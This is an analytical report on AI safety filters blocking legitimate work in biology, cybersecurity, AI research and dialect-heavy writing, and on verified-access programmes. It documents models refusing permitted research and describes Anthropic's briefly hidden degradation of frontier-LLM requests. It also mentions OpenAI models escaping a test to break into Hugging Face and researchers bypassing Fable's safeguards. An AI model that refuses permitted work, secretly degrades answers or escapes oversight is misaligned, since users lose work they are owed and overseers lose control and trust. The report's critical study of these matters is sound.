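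J has its own weakness because it gives both errors equal weight. Grok 4.20 answered about 18% of the prompts about the most dangerous targets, and Opus 4.5 answered none. Anyone who considers one missed weapon worse than many blocked scientists could reasonably prefer Opus 4.5 despite its lower score. J also counts every refusal in the last group as a success, although those prompts describe legitimate research and a scientist working on a treatment for a bacterial toxin would consider such a refusal a mistake.

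The comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 is more reliable because it hardly depends on how one weighs the errors. Both models refused every prompt about the most dangerous targets. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many prompts about harmless human proteins as Opus 4.5, while its refusal rate for the middle group rose only from 91.9% to 96.2%. On this test, Anthropic's tightening mostly affected harmless work.

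Refusal rates also varied by type of task. When the target was a harmless human protein, the four Anthropic models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure, 84% of requests to design an enzyme and all requests to make a protein more stable, though this category had only three tasks. A protein engineer would therefore have been refused far more often than a colleague who analyses structures. Nearly all of the models' refusals cited safety policy in similar terms, which Weidener and colleagues interpret as a sign of a filter applying fixed rules.

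In *RefusalBench*, Weidener and colleagues name the toxin or organism in the prompt, and refusals rise with the danger of the target. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute and colleagues hide the hazard in a file, and these hazards got through more easily than routine work. The difference in where the danger appears explains the seeming disagreement, since a filter that reacts mainly to words would produce both results.

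### The biologists' complaint and Anthropic's defence

Biologists have good evidence that the filters block legitimate work. It is much less certain how much this hinders discovery, because none of the three studies followed real research projects. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* argues that hyping the models' dangers invites harsh regulation, which could slow the search for new therapies for decades. It describes a hypothetical future in which every model carries the restrictions that Fable 5 had at release, so that people could not ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. Anthropic has since lifted most of the restrictions on such questions. The argument about professional research still stands, but it is a forecast.

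The best evidence of what researchers are missing comes from Anthropic, which had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 targets. Two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory, and nearly half worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. If ordinary laboratories could expect a success rate anywhere near that, being sent to a weaker model would be a serious loss.

Anthropic defends the filter by pointing to the same abilities. It says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the person could not find elsewhere. It also cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This is evidence that the model could help malicious actors and that some might want its help. Neither the launch announcement nor the August one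 describes an attack that the filter stopped. The lack of an example is only a weak argument against the company, since a single successful attack could be catastrophic and nobody would want to wait for one, but it leaves the size of the filter's benefit unknown.

Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, which is a reason to block requests by subject and not by apparent intent. *BioSecBench-Refusal* gives this defence some support, though the paper does not stress it. The benchmark's hazardous tasks are disguised in this way, and the stricter systems stopped more of them, up to 62% compared with 1% for the most permissive. But they did so by also refusing a great deal of routine work, and even the strictest let through more than a third of the hazardous tasks.

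An attacker blocked by Claude can also use another model. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 further prompts that any responsible model should refuse, with an openly harmful aim and no medical or defensive purpose. All four Anthropic models refused every time, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 each refused once in 75 attempts. Blocking a request on Claude therefore deprives an attacker, or a legitimate biologist, only of the help Claude could have given beyond what the permissive models provide. As those models improve, the filter will protect the public less, and researchers will lose less when it blocks them.

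## Blocked requests in computer security, programming and AI research

In computer security, a legitimate request and a harmful one can have identical wording. Security workers read malware to learn what it does, take software apart to find weaknesses, and prove that a weakness is real by writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Penetration testers break into a client's network with the client's permission, which makes the work legal, but a classifier has no way to check that they have it.

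In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was responding to a break-in by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Its security team wanted AI to help analyse the attack logs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says these filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) reported that the company had not named the model involved, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news analysis, identifies Claude Opus and Fable.

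In July, Anthropic published the four categories of security work that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, evading antivirus software, smuggling out stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
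| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, incident response, taking malware apart | Allow |

When Fable blocks a penetration tester, the block therefore follows Anthropic's rule as written. Anthropic concedes that security professionals routinely do high-risk work, and that only their identity and authorisation distinguish it from crime. Hugging Face was doing incident response, which Anthropic classes as benign, so if Fable blocked it, the block was a mistake even by Anthropic's definition.

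Anthropic's July list treats taking malware apart as benign, but its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page updated in October, warns that the classifiers on its generally available models may interrupt malware analysis. A malware analyst who gets blocked can't tell from these two pages whether the block was an error or followed a rule.

Filters can block such work, and models can also refuse it themselves. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) gave that name to the tendency of safety-trained models to refuse authorised defensive tasks.

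### What users see when a cyber filter fires

*I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a blog post by someone familiar with offensive security work, reproduces the error message that appeared in Claude Code when Anthropic's Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, stopped working on a request. The blogger had asked about new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer performs certain actions, such as saving a version of the code. The message advised editing the last request or starting a new session, linked to a form for verified access and suggested an older model for repeated refusals. Attackers can also use scripts that run automatically, so the request may have been closer to what the restrictions are meant to block than it sounds.

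Fable 5 instead falls back to an Opus model and notifies the user.

OpenAI also chose rerouting when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Its monitors sent suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. They partly judged whole accounts, so a developer's security work could cause unrelated requests to be rerouted. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. At first, only a test version of its command-line tool notified users of rerouting. Other users with access to the API logs could check there which model had answered.

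OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that companies using its most cyber-capable models through the API may temporarily lose access to the model if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. One person's activity can cause everyone in the organisation to lose access unless the company has attached identifiers to its end users. If it has, OpenAI may cut off a single user instead, after human review and warnings.

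OpenAI also blocks individual requests from organisations that have arranged for it not to retain their data, and the error can arrive in the middle of an answer. A company usually regains access after seven days and has to contact support to get it back sooner. A false positive could therefore leave a small security firm without access for a working week. OpenAI expects the safeguards to affect "only a small portion of traffic". A security firm can infer little from that estimate, because its own traffic is far from typical.

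### Complaints from April to November 2026

Complaints about Claude Code's filter had been rising since October 2025 and multiplied after the release of Opus 4.7. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises a report in The Register, reports more than 30 complaints on the tool's GitHub page in April. Some users said the filter had blocked prompts in Russian or teaching material for cybersecurity courses. Others had already obtained an exemption for security work, but the API failed to recognise it.

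We can't calculate an error rate from thirty complaints, because most users never file a report and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many requests passed. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, is better placed to judge because it sees errors from many customers. In a forum thread titled *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a reply on Cursor's behalf described Opus 4.7's filters as noticeably stricter than its predecessor's and reported many false positives "on legit code". However, the reply gave no numbers, and Cursor was also explaining why the fault was not its own.

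Fable 5 followed in June with a much larger safety margin. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, this was because Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, whose hacking ability Anthropic had considered too dangerous for public release. One of the bug reports that Claburn found concerned a user who wanted help editing a résumé for a job as an application security architect. Anthropic used such complaints in its own defence in a June statement on access to the model, writing that its safeguards were so strong that "many users have complained that they are overly broad".

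On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

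Anthropic then tested whether the researchers had obtained anything other models would not provide. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and put Fable back on sale with this classifier on 1 July. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

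Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass. But if its comparison is right, the new classifier withheld almost nothing from attackers, who could get the same help from weaker models, while programmers faced more interruptions. In return, programmers regained access to Fable, since the government lifted the controls the day before the relaunch and might not have done so without the new classifier.

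Anthropic's written rules now allow more than its filters do. The German report *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the usage policy in force since 12 November expressly allows people to do security research on systems they own. Under the policy, being blocked does not in itself count as a violation. Anthropic tells all users that they can look for vulnerabilities in their own source code.

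In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026), published a week after the policy took effect, a developer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. Claude found a flaw that needed only a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. The post collected more than 500 points on the discussion site Hacker News, which suggests that many programmers sympathised but doesn't show how many had had the same experience. Cornelißen, who points out that the developer does not name the Claude model involved, blames the technology, because a filter can detect that a request looks like an attack but not who owns the project.

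### Interrupted sessions and wasted money

Programming tools are especially prone to false positives because they run long sessions and read many files, any of which can set off the filter. A suspicious passage that stays in the conversation can set it off again when the user asks for something harmless. The April error message's advice to start a new session fits this explanation. So does a complaint on Cursor's forum, *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), about blocks on requests as simple as changing a setting from "true" to "false". The user reported that the error became more frequent with repetition, but did not establish the cause.

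Starting again clears the suspicious text, along with everything else the model has learned about the code during the session. This can be a serious loss when an agent has been working for hours. It can also leave a security review half finished, as the ./techtipsy developer found, so the owner knows that the agent found one hole but not whether there are others. These accounts and the companies' documentation show that sessions do break in this way, but not how often.

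The evidence on wasted money is even thinner. Developments Today's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Launch Met with User Backlash* reports the complaint that people were paying for harmless prompts that Fable blocked, at a higher price per token than for earlier models. The complaint has some basis, since Anthropic charges API customers for some blocked requests, but the article draws on social media posts and gives no total for the money lost.

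Testers have measured how much blocks can lower a model's performance, although not on security work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Fable refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. On a broader index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Fable came first, 3.5% ahead of Opus 4.8, when Opus answered the questions that Fable had refused. When testers counted refusals as failures, Fable's standing dropped significantly. Falling back to another model thus preserves most of a model's value on general tasks, unlike a block alone. The loss from a fallback may be greater in security, since hacking is one of the abilities in which Anthropic considers Fable's underlying model far better than its other models.

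### Defenders who turn to open-weight models

After the filters blocked its investigation, Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware, where no provider monitors its use. The attack had involved more than 17,000 actions, and Hugging Face says AI let it finish the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Because Hugging Face ran the model on its own systems, the stolen credentials mentioned in the logs never left them.

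Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, argues that the switch delayed the response and that most organisations could not have made it. Hugging Face's business includes hosting open-weight models, and it has staff who can set one up at short notice. SC Media reports that Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure before an attack. A hospital or local council that followed this advice would have to pay for hardware and expertise to protect itself against false positives from another organisation's monitor.

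The ./techtipsy developer also turned to an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, hosted in the European Union. The model confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair. These are two well-described cases of defenders moving to open-weight models. There may be many more, but the sources give no count.

When a defender leaves, the platform loses a customer, but the public loses little protection because the defender was no threat. Attackers may have already left too, which would be more troubling. ./techtipsy argues that criminals use models without safeguards, so the filters stop only people who follow the rules. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, supports part of this argument, judging that freely available models have become extremely useful for offensive work. It cites an independent evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 was competitive with the leading American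 models of its time on structured security tasks.

The argument is much weaker for abilities that open-weight models lack. The attack on Hugging Face shows what the strongest models can do with their safeguards off. If Fable can find vulnerabilities that no downloadable model can, blocking that work deprives attackers of something valuable. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, drew the opposite lesson. In a wire report on the attack, Soni and Singh quote his call for all defenders to have more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones". His company would benefit commercially from that, and unrestricted models would also help attackers.

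Anthropic's categories are a compromise meant to block only the discovery of flaws that the strongest models alone can find. Anthropic reasons that defenders gain more than attackers from learning about flaws that many tools could reveal. The safety margin undermines this compromise when it stops a developer from finding an ordinary flaw, because the developer then has to do without help or go elsewhere, while an attacker can find the same flaw with another model.

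### The hidden safeguards on AI research

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, its restrictions on biology and security were visible to users, but it intended a third set to go unnoticed. These restrictions applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic designed the model to still answer these requests, but less well and without telling the user.

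The company disclosed this in a paragraph of Fable's 319-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Claburn quotes the methods the company listed. One was to alter the user's prompt before the model answered. Another was to use steering vectors, which adjust the numerical activity inside the model to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The third was parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains a model by changing only a small number of its internal values.

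Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these figures imply a heavy burden on those organisations. If nearly all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average amount, Anthropic would have degraded about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send more than average, which would lower the share. The estimate doesn't separate rival developers from academics or others whom the classifier might catch by mistake.

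AI safety experts objected immediately, as did Anthropic's usual critics. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it strengthened the case of those who see AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would continue to use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared the policy would harm people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease, though on the second day nobody could have known which projects the measures had affected.

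Understanding AI reports a worry that academics would no longer be able to benchmark Fable. A researcher who gets a poor result can't tell whether the model is weak or the safeguard is active. This is true even for researchers whose requests the classifier never flagged.

Anthropic gave way on the evening of 10 June and said that flagged requests would from then on openly fall back to Opus 4.8. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals altogether, which Anthropic did not do.

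In its apology, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. It reasons that a visible safeguard has to be broader than a hidden one and therefore catches more innocent people. This is plausible because a visible fallback lets a rival see exactly which requests the classifier catches and look for ones that just escape it, so the company has to widen the classifier's range as a safety margin. A smaller margin may be enough if the rival doesn't know when the safeguard is active.

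However, secrecy is least effective against the people it is meant to stop. A well-funded AI laboratory can run the same task on several models, notice that Fable's answers are worse and work out what triggers the difference. Anthropic had also announced the practice in a public document, so rivals knew to look for it. A graduate student with one subscription is much less likely to discover that the answers have been made worse.

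Even if hidden safeguards catch fewer innocent users, each error can do far more harm. If the visible version catches three times as many, the hidden version does less total harm only if its errors are less than three times as harmful. A researcher who sees a fallback notice can accept the weaker answer or switch to another company's model, perhaps losing an hour. A researcher who unknowingly receives bad advice may build on it for days and then publish a wrong result. Users also can't report errors they don't notice, so Anthropic would have had less information to help it correct the classifier.

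Anthropic's other filters are also evidence against the claim. Attackers have just as much reason to probe the filters for biology and cybersecurity, where the potential harm is greater, but Anthropic made those visible from the start and accepted a larger safety margin instead. For AI research, the company could test its claim by publishing the share of traffic that the visible safeguard flags and comparing it with the 0.03% it expected from the hidden one. It would also have to check a sample of the flags by hand, because a higher share could mean that the filter was catching more rivals.

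## Verified access for professionals

Anthropic deliberately blocks the general public from using its platform for the work that penetration testers and virologists do, so these professionals need the platform to know who they are. In 2025, Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers after staff manually checked their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. Anthropic and OpenAI now run application schemes on the same principle.

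### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced a single level of access with three tiers on 6 October. In the announcement, the company says the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", so a security team that wants to use Claude fully has to apply.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
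|---|---|---|---|
| **Work it unlocks** | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| **Who may apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| **Users covered** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

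All three tiers include Mythos and recent Opus and Sonnet models, but applicants need a paid plan. At every tier, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Its filters on other subjects stay in place, so a security analyst at a vaccine laboratory could get help with malware and still trigger the biology filter.

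An individual applying for Defense Access has to describe their security work and show a physical passport or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation has to give its legal name, address and registration number. It must also attest that its staff sign in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the codes that connect its software to Claude, at least once every seven days.

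Red Team Access requires evidence of offensive work. An established testing firm needs one item from a short list, such as a recent credit for discovering a catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without any of these must have been in business for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent redacted report, contract or client reference. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government together review each organisation for Specialized Access.

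Approval covers only work on the applicant's own systems. A firm that tests other companies' networks, as penetration testing firms typically do, needs a second approval for each service it sells. Its clients may receive finished reports but may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), OpenAI launched Daybreak in May and added two tiers in August. Individuals and organisations can both apply for Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red, for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, is for organisations.

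OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, pay for a plan, verify their identity and register a hardware security key, a small physical device used for signing in. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and the work they want to do. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which may disadvantage someone who defends a single small business.

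The two companies treat individuals differently. Anthropic gives a verified individual access to Mythos for defensive work. Daybreak Blue loosens the filters on GPT-6 Sol and several older models, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has Daybreak Red. An independent researcher therefore can't get looser filters on Astra.

Both companies warn that their systems may still block approved users from doing permitted work. Daybreak is also off by default, so an approved user who forgets to switch it on gets the ordinary filters.

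### Access for biologists

Anthropic set up its Life Sciences Verification Program in partnership with the US government. Anthropic says the program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology.

OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before granting access. Researchers outside such institutions cannot join the programme.

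Some biologists will find it easier to use another model than to apply for verified access. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post from September, describes a question about a method for removing human cells from clinical samples. Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro answered in under four minutes for five cents. The molecular biologist who wrote the question gave that answer 85%, and gave one from the older Opus 5 75%. Opus 5.5's refusal cost half as much as DeepSeek's answer. One question marked by one expert can't rank the models, but it shows that verification programmes have to compete with open models that answer without an application.

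### How verification changes the numbers

The main argument for verified access is that it separates groups with different rates of misuse. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 requests about security work, of which 100 come from attackers, and its filter flags 95% of the harmful requests and 10% of the legitimate ones. Suppose also that half of the legitimate requests come from users who verify themselves, and that attackers send 2 of their 100 requests from verified accounts. For verified users, the platform loosens the filter so that it flags only 1% of legitimate requests, but it then catches only half of the harmful ones.

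| | Legitimate requests | Harmful requests | Legitimate but flagged | Harmful but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone, without verification** | 99,900 | 100 | 9,990 | 5 |
| **Verified users** | 49,950 | 2 | about 500 | 1 |
| **Unverified users** | 49,950 | 98 | 4,995 | about 5 |

Verification reduces wrong flags by 45%, and only about one more harmful request gets through. Precision across the platform rises from 0.9% to 1.7%. If real programmes work like this, their benefits far outweigh their harms.

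The benefit goes almost entirely to the people who verify. Among unverified users, the share of harmful requests doubles to about 1 in 500 because many legitimate users have left the group. A flag in this group is now twice as likely to be correct, but a legitimate user still has a 10% chance of being blocked on each request. The platform also has more reason to tighten the filter for unverified users.

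The arrangement also depends on keeping attackers out of the verified group. If they sent 20 of their 100 requests from verified accounts, the filter would miss 14 harmful requests instead of 5. Attackers have reason to try, since verified accounts offer looser filters and, at Anthropic, a model that the public can't use. They could also steal a verified account instead of fooling the reviewers, which helps explain the requirements for hardware keys and short-lived API keys. Real professionals may also intend harm. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* concerns people whom Anthropic itself called researchers.

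Anthropic's earlier programme, Project Glasswing, gave Mythos to organisations securing the most critical software. It helped uncover more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Weaker or more heavily filtered models might have found some of these flaws, but the number is large enough to suggest that vetted access is very useful to defenders.

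### What applicants pay

Verification spares professionals many blocked requests, but they must submit documents, wait for a decision and accept closer supervision. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), a French trade report, says verified security specialists accept more surveillance in exchange for using Claude without its filters. This overstates what they get, because some filters remain.

Even a two-day wait is too long in an emergency. Hugging Face analysed its break-in within hours once it had a model that didn't refuse its requests, so an application filed on the day of the attack would not have helped. Security teams have to apply before they need access. Red Team applicants currently wait more than two weeks because of high demand, and those who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about another five business days after approval.

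Neither company's guidance gives the number of applications or the share approved, so there is no way to estimate how often the companies turn away legitimate professionals. A wrongful rejection is also a false positive, and it can harm the applicant more than a blocked message does because the filters stay in place for all their later work. At Anthropic, a rejected applicant can try again after seven days with stronger evidence. OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt at verification, but its support staff can't override a final decision or explain the checks behind it.

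OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected and apologised for what it called "our error". Those users had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. Under the security rules, a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may also lose the whole account permanently.

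Data retention can be a bigger obstacle than identity checks. Many businesses use AI under zero-retention agreements, which bar the provider from keeping their prompts and outputs. Anthropic normally requires members of its cyber programme to give up zero retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company began keeping data for 30 days with Fable 5 so that its monitors could spot misuse spread over many sessions and accounts.

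Anthropic acknowledges that many customers found this hard to accept, especially in regulated industries. A bank may have to notify its customers and update contracts before another company can store its data. Other rules restrict who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can join the cyber programme and keep zero retention for internal work, but a company without an exemption can't join on those terms, even if it has promised its clients zero retention. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, only organisations with an exemption can join at all, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of flags that Anthropic otherwise requires.

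Anthropic plans to store the data in the customer's own cloud account and send any flags to the customer's staff. This could also correct errors faster, since a bank's security team, unlike Anthropic's reviewers, knows whether it authorised a penetration test. Anthropic promised a phased introduction from autumn 2026, but its current programme rules describe the system as not yet generally available.

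### Who falls outside

Independent security researchers can get some access, but less than companies. Anthropic offers them Defense Access, which covers bug bounty work (finding flaws that companies pay outsiders to report) but not writing exploits or penetration testing. A freelance tester who has registered a company might qualify for the Red Team tier with a credited vulnerability in the company's name. Without that or similar proof, the company needs two certified testers, which rules out anyone who works alone. Money may be less of a barrier, since OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure organisations to apply for subsidised access, but doesn't guarantee it.

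Neither cyber programme has a category for students. OpenAI turns away under-18s, including teenagers learning security at school. An adult student can apply as an individual, but a beginner may have little security work to describe to Anthropic. Universities can apply to Anthropic as organisations, so some students may get access that way. Programmes could also let teachers vouch for students. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions in roughly this way, by letting a verified principal investigator add the members of a research team. The offer makes Claude cheaper for the team but doesn't loosen the filters.

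People in some countries can't qualify, whatever evidence they provide. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and can't approve applicants where it is unavailable. In October, Anthropic said it considers an organisation's legal environment, the risk that others could divert advanced capabilities, and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to give them access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible, but they mean a hospital's security team can be denied access because of its government's conduct.

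These programmes loosen filters on cybersecurity or biology, so they don't help a novelist plotting a murder, a journalist studying extremist propaganda or a criminal lawyer reading a client's threatening messages. The studies of wrongful blocks described so far cover medicine, biology and computing, so they don't show how often monitors wrongly block people in these professions.

Verification might work for lawyers, because bar associations keep registers that a platform could check. The retention problem would remain, since their clients' messages are confidential. Verification would achieve very little for novelists. Anyone can claim to be writing a novel, including someone planning a murder, so self-declared novelists might have much the same base rate of misuse as the general public.

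People who can't prove their profession depend on improvements that apply to everyone. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut false positives in cybersecurity by 60%, partly by allowing all users to search for software vulnerabilities without verifying their identity.

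## Errors that follow dialect and language

Penetration testers can prove their occupation and apply for looser filters, but no such programme exists for people whom a filter flags because of how they write. These errors usually begin in the training data. If the people who label the data mark ordinary sentences in a dialect as offensive, the classifier learns to treat the dialect's grammar and spelling as signs of offence.

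Accurate labels can have the same effect when a word appears mostly in abusive posts. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that in HateXplain, a collection of posts used in hate speech research, 85% of the sentences containing certain neutral words for minority groups were labelled "hate speech". A classifier trained on such data can do well in tests by flagging every post that contains the word "gay".

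Two studies in 2019 found that automated detectors of abusive language were biased against African American English. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that markers of the dialect correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on the data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect or its author identified as African American. Labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its dialect, so at least some of the bias came from the labelling. For *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found the bias in all five. They warned that such filters may discriminate against the people most often targeted by abuse.

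### Identity words and reclaimed slurs

Several companies offer moderation APIs, which score a text for hate or harassment and let the customer decide what to do with it. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five of these services in 2024. In one experiment, they changed only the group named in each sentence. Scores rose for most minority groups, and most consistently for LGBTQIA+ people, although words for Latino people often scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias of this kind. Google's made some of the worst errors. It flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jews, although half of the 400 were harmless.

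The researchers also read a sample of the wrongly flagged texts. Of those flagged by OpenAI's service, 15% were neutral sentences that mentioned a group, 10% used a slur that a group has reclaimed, and 7% were in dialect. These shares partly reflect what the test collections contained. The service also missed 53% of the hateful posts in a collection focused on implicit hate and stereotypes. A filter can therefore harm minority users both by blocking their harmless posts and by letting through abuse that avoids the obvious words.

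Newer filters still have trouble with reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested filters on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs and had been judged by at least five members of the relevant community. WildGuard, a filter from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. On the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, nearly every system agreed with the community's judgement less often than chance would predict. On an AI platform, such errors could affect someone who wants help with song lyrics or a message to a friend.

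The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filters. The annotators answered assuming that the writer belonged to the group, but the basic test prompt did not mention this, and a text often contains no clue to who wrote it. Also, WildGuard's developers built it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

Instructing a filter that reclaimed language is not a violation helps only partly. When Chance and Chang gave Google's ShieldGemma this instruction, its average score for reclaimed uses fell by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for derogatory uses also fell, by 0.06, so the filter became more likely to miss real abuse.

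### Five dialects and the filters on image generators

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters that check prompts for image generators. They took 4,616 prompts in standard American English, 2,400 of them harmless and 2,216 harmful, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each in five dialects. They ran all the versions through two research filters (NSFW-T and LatentGuard) and OpenAI's moderation API.

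| Variety of English | NSFW-T: harmless prompts flagged | LatentGuard: harmless prompts flagged | OpenAI: harmless prompts flagged | OpenAI: harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 0.2% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% | 0.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 29.8% |
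| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 0.2% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts nearly three times as often in Chicano English as in standard English, and twice as often in African American English. It flagged Jamaican English only half as often as standard English, so filters do not flag every non-standard dialect more often. OpenAI's filter showed no clear difference between dialects on harmless prompts, but it flagged so few (five of the 2,400 in standard English and two in African American English) that the test could easily have missed a real difference.

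A filter might react to any unfamiliar text, whether or not it is in dialect. To check this, the researchers added random typing errors to the standard prompts until these were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were, according to a model that represents the meaning of text as numbers. The typing errors changed NSFW-T's flag rate for harmless prompts by less than half a percentage point, so this filter reacted to something specific to the dialects. In one example, a prompt for a picture of a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typing errors and 0.92 in African American English. (The dialect version also called the boy's jump "sick", so slang may have contributed.)

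With LatentGuard, by contrast, typing errors alone raised the flag rate for harmless prompts by between 2.5 and 5.2 points. This accounts for most of the increase for African American English and exceeds the entire increase for Jamaican English. A filter like this also burdens people who spell badly or are still learning English.

NSFW-T and LatentGuard also caught more harmful prompts when the prompts were in African American English, so the dialect affected them much as a lower flagging threshold would. NSFW-T's detection rate rose from 72% to 88% and LatentGuard's from 37% to 52%. Kim and colleagues describe LatentGuard's increase as over-flagging, but it is correct to flag a request for a harmful image.

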